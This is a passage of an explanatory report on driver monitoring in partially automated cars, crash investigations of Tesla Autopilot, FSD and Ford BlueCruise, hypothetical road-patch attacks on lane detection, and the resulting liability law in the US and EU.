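In a document about lane-support systems, NHTSA stresses the need to reduce false alerts, because drivers can switch a system off and then get no benefit from it. Attacks are so rare that even a good detector would mostly raise false alarms. If a driver met one attack in a million hours and the detector gave one false alarm every 100 hours, it would give 10,000 false alarms for each real one. After a few dozen false alarms, the driver would be unlikely to react to a real one in 1.2 seconds.

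### Watching the hands and watching the eyes

Driver monitoring uses sensors to check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel or eyes are on the road, and alerts the driver if they aren't. The older method measures torque, the turning force that a resting hand applies to the steering wheel. It can detect that something is pulling on the wheel, but not whether the driver is looking at the road. Tesla relied on this method, and some drivers found it easy to fool, according to AgriNews (2023). Other cars have touch sensors in the rim, so the driver doesn't have to pull on the wheel.

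Camera systems track the driver's head or eyes instead. This allows hands-free driving, but a camera pointed at the face may miss what the hands are doing. Checking the hands helps the driver reach the wheel sooner, and checking the eyes helps the driver notice the drift sooner. Neither check can detect the kind of misplaced trust the Volvo drivers had.

A driver can comply with a weak monitor and still be inattentive. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that in most of the Autopilot crashes NHTSA was reviewing, the evidence suggested drivers had complied with Tesla's alerts. NHTSA asked Tesla to justify how long it let drivers keep their hands off the wheel before warning them.

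### Why monitoring can't rescue a driver during the attack

Monitoring systems usually allow the driver several seconds before they respond. BMW's test car used a sound and a message to alert the driver after they had looked away for three to five seconds. If that had no effect, the car issued an urgent demand to take over four seconds later. After another four seconds, it began braking in jerks, and it stopped unless the driver pressed the accelerator.

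A car steering at the ISO limits reaches the lane line on a highway in 0.98 seconds. If an attack begins as the driver looks away, the car therefore leaves its lane at least two seconds before the first alert. Shortening the alert delay to one second would still be too slow, and it would set off an alert almost every time the driver checked a mirror or the speedometer.

Monitoring can cut short the longest lapses, which account for a large share of the time drivers spend looking away. Suppose that 90% of a driver's off-road glances last one second and 10% last ten, with eight seconds of watching the road between glances. The driver is then looking away 19% of the time. If an attack begins during a glance, the driver takes an average of 2.9 seconds to look up, by the formula used earlier for glances already under way. If an alert after four seconds brings the driver's eyes back within another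 second, the ten-second glances become five-second ones. The share of time spent looking away falls to 15%, and the average wait for the driver to look up falls to 1.2 seconds.

The glances are hypothetical, but the pattern should hold more widely. This kind of monitoring helps a lot with long lapses in attention, but it doesn't help with two-second glances at a screen because it never flags them.

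By the earlier estimates, even perfect attention would barely raise the share of drivers who stay in their highway lane during the strongest attacks. Monitoring therefore helps most where there is some room for error on the road or the attack is weak.

### Whether reminders work

Blanco and colleagues tested reminders to watch the road as well as takeover alerts. Some drivers got a reminder after looking away for two seconds, some after seven, and some not at all. Drivers in the seven-second group watched the road more after each reminder, but they had been paying very little attention before it. The two-second group showed no such increase but was the most attentive over the whole experiment, probably because the reminders came before the drivers' attention had dropped much.

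The effect weakened slightly over time. Drivers took 2.4 seconds to respond to a prompt in the first hour and 3.0 seconds in the second and third. Some ignored the prompt's first stage, a light, until the seat began to vibrate five seconds later. Nobody had told them what the prompts were for, so an owner who knew might respond differently.

Evidence from longer use on real roads is more favourable. *Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI* (2025) followed 27 drivers for 14 months as they drove 354,768 miles with a Level 2 system switched on. The drivers were highly responsive to the system's attention reminders. This is good evidence that people don't learn to ignore reminders, though a driver can respond promptly every time and still look away soon afterwards.

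### How production systems compare

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) began rating these safeguards in March 2024. Its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) covers 14 systems from nine makers. IIHS rated one system, Teammate on the Lexus LS, "acceptable", two "marginal" and 11 "poor".

To try to defeat the monitoring, the engineers covered the camera, hid the driver's face, had the driver look down and had the driver let go of the wheel. In hands-free cars, the driver also held a phone-sized foam block. No system passed every test. Ford's came close but failed to detect that the driver's hands were full. The BMW and Mercedes-Benz systems could both detect hands off the wheel, but BMW's didn't react to a covered camera or face, and the Mercedes-Benz had no driver camera.

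Even the IIHS standard is slow compared with an attack. Under it, a system should give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a light, within ten seconds of the driver disengaging, and begin slowing the car within 35 seconds. Lexus Teammate gave its first alerts after four seconds and began slowing the car after 16. Seven systems did not give both kinds of alert within 15 seconds.

IIHS also marks down systems that switch off lane centering when the driver makes a small steering correction, as GM's Super Cruise and both of Tesla's systems did. It argues that this discourages drivers from taking part in the steering. This complicates the makers' claim that overriding is easy, because a system that gives way to a light touch helps a driver steer away from a false lane but may teach drivers to keep their hands still the rest of the time.

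### Tesla's 2023 recall

A second drawback of light-touch overrides is that drivers can trigger them by accident. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) analyses 467 relevant crashes from the agency's investigation of Autopilot. In 111, the car left the road after the driver had accidentally cancelled Autosteer. In another 211, the front of the Tesla struck something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a capable, easily engaged system with weak checks on the driver, and that this led to foreseeable misuse.

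Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, conceding that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes, all made through software. Tesla enlarged the attention warning on some models and moved it higher on the screen. It tightened monitoring just after a driver engages Autopilot, and near traffic controls away from highways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings would lose Autopilot for a week. Tesla also added an optional setting that cancels cruise control when the driver accidentally overrides the steering, so that the car slows noticeably and the driver realises Autosteer is off.

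None of these changes would warn a driver that the car was following a false lane. The one-week suspension could still help indirectly by giving habitually inattentive drivers a reason to watch the road.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It had found 20 crashes involving cars with the new software, including five after accidental steering overrides. In tests with the cabin camera covered, it could find no difference in when the warnings began. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) adds that part of the remedy requires the owner to opt in and is easy to reverse; the agency's testers could change the setting while driving.

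A count of twenty crashes doesn't show whether the recall reduced the crash rate, because the rate also depends on how far people drove with Autopilot on. NHTSA asked Tesla for that weekly mileage. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024), Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire first response, so no public version exists. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8% of the cars had received the update by January 2026, but it doesn't measure the update's effect on crashes.

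### Monitoring in 2026

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade association, recommends driver monitoring as standard equipment on Level 2 cars with lane centering. The industry no longer argues that instructions are enough, and the dispute is now about how good the monitoring must be.

Ford's experience suggests that a system can meet the requirements for attention reminders and still fail to keep drivers attentive. In 2024, Ford's systems met every IIHS requirement for these reminders, though they rated poor overall. CBT News' *NTSB faults Ford BlueCruise* reports that in March 2026, after two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, found that Ford's monitoring did not effectively address distraction and disengagement. The board also found that both crashes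 would still have happened with an updated version of the system.

Tesla's more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving, faces similar questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) opens an inquiry into whether it detects lane markings accurately, responds to them properly, and gives the driver adequate warnings. In March 2026, NHTSA moved a separate investigation of the system to the stage that typically precedes a recall and widened it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

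Koopman argues that as the automation improves, monitoring will have to become "attention management", in which the car actively helps the driver stay attentive and does not steer for a driver who isn't. Tesla's week-long suspension is a crude step in that direction, but it comes only after repeated lapses, while an attack using a patch on the road can succeed during a single lapse.

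## Crashes in which a car misread the road and the driver did not correct it

Lane-centering systems have steered cars towards concrete barriers without any attacker involved. These crashes are the nearest thing to a real-world test of whether drivers can take over in time, because the drivers were not in an experiment and were not waiting for a failure. Researchers could not ethically run such a test on unsuspecting drivers.

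### Mountain View, March 2018

On the morning of 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was travelling south on Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with Autosteer and adaptive cruise control on. Ahead, an exit lane split off to the left. A gore, the paved wedge between diverging lanes, separated it from the Tesla's lane, and a concrete barrier began further along the gore. A gore has a painted line on each side, so lane-detection software can mistake it for a lane. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, the car moved left into the gore, continued along it and hit the crash cushion in front of the barrier at about 71 mph (114 km/h). The driver died in hospital.

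According to the NTSB's preliminary report of June 2018, the Tesla was following another vehicle at about 65 mph eight seconds before the crash. One second later it began to steer left. By four seconds before the crash it was no longer following a vehicle, and in the last three seconds it sped up from 62 to nearly 71 mph, towards the 75 mph set on the cruise control. The driver neither braked nor steered away. The car had detected hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds, but not during the last six.

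Seven seconds is much longer than the second or so that a strong attack leaves the driver. Even if the first two seconds of the Tesla's drift were too slight to notice, an attentive driver who took 1.5 seconds to react could have begun to steer back with more than three seconds left.

The NTSB concluded that the driver did not respond because of distraction, probably from a game on a mobile phone, and overreliance on Autopilot. Its statement of probable cause also includes the car steering into the gore "due to system limitations". It lists Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. The injuries were worse because the state had not repaired the crash cushion after an earlier collision wrecked it.

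For the driver, this failure was much like an attack on lane detection, because the software steered along a path that was not a lane. The big difference is the time available to the driver. The Mountain View crash is strong evidence that a steering error can go uncorrected for several seconds, but it can't show that an attentive driver would have been too slow.

### The 956 crashes in the Autopilot investigation

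NHTSA closed its investigation EA22-002 in April 2024, after Tesla's recall. According to *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the agency reviewed 956 crashes from early 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been on. It set many of them aside, including 165 that were another vehicle's fault and 131 that it had too little information to assess. The largest remaining group was 211 frontal crashes, which killed 14 people and injured 49.

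For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five seconds in 42, and less than two seconds in only eight.

They could also reconstruct what the driver did in 135 incidents. The driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all in 82% of them, and steered that late or not at all in 78%.

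Fortune (2022) reported that, at an earlier stage of the investigation, Autopilot was found to have disengaged less than a second before the crash on average. A driver who waited for the system to hand back control would have had too little time to act.

NHTSA concluded that most of these crashes were avoidable, as carmakers could fairly point out. An attentive driver can deal with a hazard visible for five seconds. The figures therefore support the claim that drivers can override the system, but undermine the assumption that they will be ready to.

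These crashes are only indirect evidence about attacks that use a patch on the road. In most of the frontal crashes, the car probably failed to stop for an obstacle that an attentive driver could see well in advance. With a patch, the driver usually gets no useful warning until the car begins to move sideways.

Two smaller groups of crashes are closer to an attack because the cars left their lanes. In one group, drivers accidentally overrode Autosteer. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in the more detailed part of its review, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. The drivers must have been touching the wheel when they overrode Autosteer, so a hand on the wheel did not guarantee a quick correction. But these cars left their lanes because nobody was steering, whereas a patch makes the software steer the wrong way.

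The other group consists of 53 crashes on wet or otherwise slippery roads. Once these cars lost their grip, they generally left the lane almost immediately and often hit a barrier. A strong attack can push a car out of its lane at a similar speed, but on a road with so little grip, the driver may not be able to steer back.

### Official investigations since 2025

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating how Full Self-Driving (FSD) handles lane markings and other traffic rules in about 2.9 million Teslas. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 18 complaints, two crash reports and two media reports about cars going the wrong way. The alleged errors include entering oncoming lanes during or after a turn, crossing double yellow lines while driving straight, and trying to turn onto a road despite wrong-way signs. In some incidents, the car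 appeared to change into an oncoming lane "with little notice to a driver or opportunity to intervene".

NHTSA said it would examine whether drivers had adequate time to respond, and whether some manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision" when the car performs them unexpectedly. By the time it asked Tesla for more information, it had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports of possible traffic violations, which also included running red lights. All of these are allegations for the agency to check.

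NHTSA's separate investigation of FSD in poor visibility concerns another kind of silent failure. CBT News reports that the agency had identified nine crashes by the time it upgraded the investigation in 2026. The agency said that in these crashes the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras' view or did not alert the driver in time.

The main official findings about another carmaker concern Ford's BlueCruise. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, killing three people in total. Neither crash involved a sudden lane departure. According to Collision Repair Mag, investigators found that neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered just before impact. The NTSB found that the Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, probably distracted by a phone, and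 driving about 27 mph over the speed limit in a work zone. These crashes are good evidence of what happens when nobody is supervising the car, but not of how well an alert driver handles unwanted steering.

### What drivers report

The accounts that most resemble a strong attack come from drivers, and investigators have not confirmed them. One Tesla owner crashed in Toney, Alabama, in 2025 while using FSD. Futurism reports that, according to the driver, "the wheel started turning rapidly" just after an oncoming car had passed, and "I did not have any time to react". The Tesla went into a ditch, hit a tree and overturned.

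If this account is accurate, even an attentive driver might have failed to correct the car in time. But the driver may not be able to tell whether the software turned the wheel or they accidentally overrode it first. *NHTSA Complaint #11718949*, an owner's complaint reproduced by VehicleFlaws, has the same limitation. It alleges that in January 2026 FSD switched itself off about one second before a Model Y steered into a concrete divider.

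In February 2025, a Cybertruck crashed in Reno. Its driver said it stayed in a lane that was ending and did not slow down or turn until it was too late. Police confirmed the crash to Fortune (2025) but not its cause.

After a Cybertruck crashed in Houston that August, Tesla's chief executive and the driver's lawyer cited the same few seconds to support different accounts. Electrek's *Tesla says FSD was off before Cybertruck crash* describes a video in which the vehicle goes straight on at a right-hand curve and hits a barrier. The chief executive, Elon Musk, said the logs showed that the driver had switched the system off four seconds before the crash. The driver's lawyer agreed that she had taken over before the crash, but said she did so because the system was already failing, and that by then it was too late to correct the vehicle's path.

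Electrek, a news site that is often critical of Tesla, argues that four seconds may not be enough. It probably is enough if the driver braked hard throughout, because a vehicle decelerating at 8 m/s², which is realistic on dry tarmac, stops from 65 mph in about 3.6 seconds. But a driver who first tried to steer round the curve could easily have used up the remaining 0.4 seconds or so. Without the full log, the four-second figure shows only who was in control at impact, not whether the driver had a realistic chance of avoiding it.

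A fatal crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 is a reason to be careful with drivers' accounts. The driver said the car was in self-driving mode, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). FSD was engaged, but NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports, as a preliminary finding, that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going more than 70 mph on a 30 mph street when it hit a house and killed a person inside.

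Companies' reports can be just as hard to interpret. US rules require carmakers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Electrek finds that Tesla has redacted the crash description in 99.9% of its reports. In the reports that include the car's movement before the crash, leaving the lane or road is the most common category.

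A driver died in Alabama in December 2025 when a Tesla left a highway and hit two trees. Electrek's *Data confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in crash that killed a mother* matched the crash to a report in which Tesla marked the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged" at 55 mph. That entry shows that the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, but not why the car left the road. A steering error, an accidental override and a medical emergency could all produce the same entry. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added three more cases to the public list.

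### Why the record gives no failure rate

To know how often drivers fail to correct a steering error, we would need to count the successes as well. If $F$ is the number of errors that drivers failed to correct in time and $S$ the number they corrected, the failure rate is

$$r = \frac{F}{F+S}$$

Crash records include some of the errors that drivers failed to correct ($F$) and almost none of the errors they corrected ($S$). With 100 failures, the failure rate would be 10% if drivers had corrected 900 similar errors and 0.1% if they had corrected 99,900. The finding that 82% of drivers braked late or not at all has the same problem because it covers only drivers who crashed.

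The count of failures is incomplete. NHTSA found that Tesla's remote data largely covers crashes in which airbags or similar devices fired, and an airbag deploys in only 18% of crashes reported to US police. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cautions that federal crash reports do not account for how far people drive, so they can't be read as estimates of risk. The Los Angeles Times' *Most driver-assist crashes involved Teslas, new data show. But questions abound* (2022) reports that when NHTSA first published such data, the head of the NTSB called it a "fruit bowl" with many caveats.

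*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents a new dataset that includes some of the successful takeovers missing from crash records. It contains 16,446 clips of ordinary takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models. About two-thirds of the clips come from carmakers' own systems and the rest from OpenPilot. Wang and Zhou removed planned turns, lane changes and stops at junctions, leaving 6,206 takeovers during continued lane keeping or car following.

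In 65.6% of takeovers by braking or steering, these drivers began to act before the system switched off. A log of when the system disengaged can therefore make a driver look slower than they were, which matters in disputes like the one in Houston. The danger often kept growing after the takeover. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the system switched off, and in 78.5% of them the shortest time to collision was lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five.

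The dataset shows that drivers often take over without a crash report. But it can't be used to calculate the failure rate either, because it includes only moments when the system switched off, so it misses drivers who should have intervened but didn't. Wang and Zhou also focus on braking behind other vehicles rather than correcting a car that steers out of its lane.

Even a reliable estimate of how often drivers fail to correct ordinary errors might understate how often they would fail during an attack, because an attacker can choose a dangerous place and design the patch to leave the driver as little time as possible.

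### Attacks outside research

No malicious road-marking attack on an ordinary driver appears to be publicly known as of December 2026. This is hard to confirm because an attack could easily pass for an ordinary accident. In the Alabama crash, state troopers did not mention driver assistance. Investigators who don't know that software was steering have little reason to check the road surface for a computed pattern, and rain or traffic may have removed it by the time anyone looks.

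Suppose there have been $\lambda$ attacks on average over some period, and people recognise each one with probability $d$. If attacks are independent, the chance that nobody has recognised any is

$$e^{-\lambda d}$$

The probability of hearing of no attacks falls below 5% only when $\lambda d$ is more than about 3. If people would recognise every attack ($d = 1$), hearing of none makes it unlikely that the expected number, $\lambda$, was above 3. If they would recognise only one in ten ($d = 0.1$), the limit is about 30. Both recognition rates are invented, but they show why the lack of reports is strong evidence against a large campaign of attacks and much weaker evidence against a few isolated attempts.

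There are also good reasons to expect few attempts. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) raises the concern that some studies assume unrealistic attackers. The dirty road patch requires detailed knowledge of both the software and the road, though Keen's stickers were much simpler.

The lack of known attacks therefore supports the makers' claim that the threat has been rare, but not their claim that the driver can correct the car. If nobody has attacked a car on the road, no driver has had to correct a car under attack.

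## Who is liable when the driver does not take over

No court appears to have ruled on a crash caused by road markings placed to mislead a car. Lawyers would have to argue such a case from rulings on ordinary Level 2 crashes. Most of those crashes involved a driver who had stopped watching the road.

### How the law uses the instruction to be ready

The instruction to be ready to take over describes a duty the driver owes to other people. Anyone hurt because a driver ignored it can sue that driver for negligence (a failure to take reasonable care), and prosecutors can charge the driver with a driving offence. Both remain possible when lane centering is on, because a person using a Level 2 system is still driving.

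The instruction to stay ready also helps protect the maker. In Europe and most US states, makers face strict liability for defective products. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A product can be defective because of its design or because the maker failed to warn of a danger. A maker that told drivers to stay ready can argue that it warned them and that the design was safe for anyone who followed the warning.

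Juries can also use the instruction to divide the blame. Under comparative fault, a court reduces an injured person's compensation by that person's share of responsibility. A driver with a loss of $C$ and a share $f$ of the fault recovers

$$(1-f)\,C$$

In most US states, however, the driver recovers nothing once $f$ passes about one half. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), this matters a great deal for Autopilot because most of the fatal crashes killed the driver. If a jury put two-thirds of the blame on a dead driver, the family would recover nothing in those states.

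### Verdicts for Tesla before 2025

Tesla won the first two Autopilot cases to reach a jury, both in California in 2023. The plaintiffs in both alleged that the car had steered itself off course, so these cases resemble a patch attack more than the better-known later case does.

Justine Hsu sued Tesla, saying that her Model S had swerved into a kerb on a city street while Autopilot was on. The jury awarded her nothing. Jurors told Reuters afterwards that Tesla had clearly warned that the car did not drive itself, and they blamed driver distraction.

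The other case concerned Micah Lee, who died when his Model 3 veered off a highway at about 65 mph and hit a tree. Tesla argued that Lee had been drinking and that nobody could show Autopilot was on. It also repeated the steering-cap argument, telling the jury that Autopilot was designed to be unable to command so sharp a turn. The jury found no manufacturing defect by nine votes to three, so that argument seems to have worked, or at least not to have hurt Tesla's case.

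Tesla settled the lawsuit over the Mountain View crash just before trial, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, so no jury decided how to divide the blame between the car and its driver.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla's first big loss came in a case about bystanders. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He held down the accelerator, which took the car to 62 mph, although Autopilot would have kept it to 45. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was badly hurt.

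Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida for summary judgment, which ends a claim before trial if no reasonable jury could accept it. Her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) is the most detailed treatment so far of how well "the driver must be ready" works as a defence.

McGee accepted that it was his job to watch the road, and that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. Both sides agreed that he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds. Tesla argued that this made him the sole cause. Bloom disagreed, because under Florida law an injury can have several proximate causes, meaning causes close enough to the harm to carry legal liability. A jury could find that Autopilot's design had made drivers complacent, and that McGee would have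 been more attentive if Tesla had designed it differently.

The design claim rested mainly on allegations that Tesla let drivers use Autosteer on roads that its own manual ruled out and did too little to keep them attentive. McGee's record supported the second allegation. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car disabled Autopilot because he had ignored its warnings. He often restored it by shifting into park and then into drive.

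Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn because everybody knows that drivers must watch the road. Bloom thought the question was instead whether people knew the danger of relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision. McGee had thought of it as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes.

Bloom was also unimpressed by the messages on the car's screen. They told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel and be prepared to take over, but did not mention that he or others could be injured or killed if he didn't. Florida law treats such messages as instructions, which do not satisfy a duty to warn. The owner's manual did mention death and injury. McGee had not read it, which would normally defeat a claim about its warnings, but the plaintiffs' expert said the electronic manual was hard to access, and Bloom left that issue to the jury.

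In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. McGee was not a defendant, having settled separately. The jury valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's part of the compensation was therefore

$$0.33 \times (59 + 70) \approx 42.6 \text{ million dollars}$$

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate anyone. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

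The split shows that a jury can accept most of Tesla's argument about the driver and still hold the company liable. WSHB, a firm that defends companies in such cases, thinks the plaintiffs succeeded by focusing on design decisions and marketing.

### What followed the verdict

Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that any safety feature "may embolden a few reckless drivers" while making everyone else safer. If makers had to pay for those few, Tesla argued, they might stop offering the features. It also argued that Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensation a defendant owes. On the jury's figures, that would cut the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

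In February 2026, Judge Bloom upheld a $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash. She said the evidence "more than supported" the verdict, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports that several outside groups have filed briefs supporting Tesla, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, challenges only the punitive damages. It argues that Florida law rules them out when a maker met industry standards, took steps to reduce the risk, and was less to blame than someone else. It relies on a 2025 ruling in which a Florida appeals court rejected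 punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash.

The appeal appears to be undecided as of December 2026. If the foundation's argument succeeds, Tesla would still owe the $42.6 million. A driver's greater share of the blame would then limit a maker's punishment but not remove its liability.

Other cases continue to settle, including one over an Autopilot death in September 2026, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). After the crash in Katy, Texas, the family sued Tesla, alleging a design defect and a failure to warn, and the driver, alleging gross negligence, according to The Next Web (2026).

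### California and the name Autopilot

The name "Autopilot" weakened Tesla's position in Benavides, because Bloom thought it could suggest that the car did more than it could. California's Department of Motor Vehicles made a similar complaint in 2022, when it accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". An administrative law judge agreed and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The department adopted the finding in December 2025 but held back the penalty to give Tesla time to change its marketing. Tesla stopped using the name Autopilot to market its cars in California, and by February 2026 it had avoided the sales halt, as Claims Journal noted.

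Buyers suing as a group have had less success. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, undid a class action over Tesla's claims about self-driving, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*.

These disputes concern what makers led buyers to believe, which could also matter in a case about a patch attack. A maker that relies on the driver being ready to take over is in a weaker position if its advertising suggested that drivers didn't really need to be ready.

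### Prosecuting the person at the wheel

Prosecutors have so far charged drivers. In December 2019 Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla left a freeway near Los Angeles with Autopilot on, ran a red light at 74 mph and killed two people in another car. He pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received two years' probation in 2023. His was probably the first felony prosecution in the United States of a driver using this kind of system. Pennsylvania authorities charged the driver in the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash with homicide while driving under the influence. In England, a man who had moved to the passenger seat of his Tesla on a motorway admitted dangerous driving in 2018 and lost his licence for 18 months.

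None of these people faced a car that suddenly steered wrong and left them a second or less to respond. A driver who was watching the road and started to correct after 1.2 seconds would probably have committed no offence anywhere, since criminal liability generally depends on whether the driving fell below the standard of a careful driver. But that driver might struggle to prove they were paying attention. If the log shows only that nobody steered before the car crossed the line, it is hard to tell an attentive driver who was too slow from one who was asleep.

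### The moral crumple zone

People who think the law blames the wrong party often cite another prosecution. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the employee paid to supervise it was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave this pattern its usual name in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the company behind it. Her examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447, where investigators and the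 press focused on the mistakes of people whom the automation had left badly placed to act.

Somebody has to watch the road, and one argument for holding drivers liable is that they may watch it less if they expect the maker to pay for their lapses. Tesla makes roughly this point in its motion, arguing that drivers like McGee should face every legal consequence of what they do. Economists who study accident law would add that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm with the least expense or effort, and looking up from a phone takes almost none of either.

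That reply is convincing for McGee. At 62 mph, a clear view of 1,000 feet gave him about 11 seconds to notice the junction. It is much less convincing for an attentive driver whose car steers out of its highway lane as sharply as its steering limits allow, because that driver has only 0.78 seconds. Liability can persuade drivers to put down their phones, but it can't make them react faster. Many drivers already look away despite the risk to their own lives, so the threat of a lawsuit probably adds only a little deterrence.

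A carmaker that never pays when a driver was at fault gains nothing in court from lowering the steering cap or improving its check on the detected lane. Dividing fault between the driver and the carmaker, as the Benavides jury did, gives both some reason to take care. Elish's argument is strongest where the driver could not have fulfilled the duty to take over.

### The attacker

Everyone agrees that the person who laid the patch is responsible. If someone dies, a person who laid it to cause a crash can face a murder charge, and a reckless prankster can face a manslaughter charge. In 1997 a Florida jury convicted three young people of manslaughter after a stop sign went missing and three teenagers died at the junction, though an appeals court later overturned the convictions. In England and Wales, the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it a crime, even if no crash follows, to intentionally put anything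 on a road without lawful authority where the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. The maximum sentence is seven years.

It is less clear whether using a patch counts as hacking. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), by Ryan Calo, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues, found it unclear whether the main US computer-crime law covers altered road signs, because the attacker misleads the car's camera without gaining access to its computer. If a patch causes a death, this hardly matters, because the ordinary offences are serious enough.

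Attackers are hard to find and usually couldn't pay damages, so an injured person will want to sue the maker. The maker will reply that the attack broke the chain of causation, making it what US lawyers call a superseding cause. A deliberate crime by a third party often counts as one. But under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, it does not if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. For example, a hotel that negligently leaves guests' doors without locks can still be liable when a burglar gets in.

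Whether a patch attack resembles the burglary depends on whether the maker should have foreseen it. Researchers told Tesla and other companies about their attacks years ago, so those companies would find it difficult to claim that nobody had thought of one. They would do better to argue that an attack was known to be possible but too unlikely to plan for, and the lack of any known attack supports that argument. A US appeals court accepted something similar in 2017, when it upheld the dismissal of a suit by car owners against Toyota and General Motors over vehicles that researchers had shown could be hacked. The owners knew of no hacking outside controlled settings. But their complaint was about the value of their cars, and a court might be less willing to accept the argument if somebody had died. The argument would also be weaker for any crash that happened after the first publicly known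 attack.

American courts differ on how readily one person's conduct relieves another of liability. In June 2025 the Texas Supreme Court overturned a large award against a trucking company whose driver had been going too fast on ice, because a pickup had lost control and crossed into the truck's path. According to Gibson Dunn's *Texas Supreme Court Holds That Plaintiffs Must Prove Defendant's Negligence* (2025), the court held that only a party "actually responsible for the ultimate harm" is liable. A carmaker would cite that holding in any Texas lawsuit over a patch attack.

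That same month, a California appeals court reached the opposite result on a related question. A lorry without an optional collision-avoidance system had killed a woman, and her children sued Daimler Trucks for leaving the system off. Bowman and Brooke's *California Court of Appeal Rules Against Manufacturer on ADAS Claim* (2025) explains that the court found neither proximate cause nor the limits of the maker's duty prevented a jury from hearing the claim. A maker that checks the detected lane against a map only in its expensive models might therefore have to explain why it left the check out of its cheaper ones.

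### The European Union and Britain

The EU has largely settled liability by statute, while American courts decide it case by case. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, into national law. It applies to products placed on the market after that date, so cars already on the road stay under the 1985 directive.

Under the new directive, software counts as a product, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements and reasonably foreseeable use, which the directive's introductory recitals extend to misuse caused by a lack of concentration. The recitals add that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Both points weaken a defence based on telling the driver to be ready.

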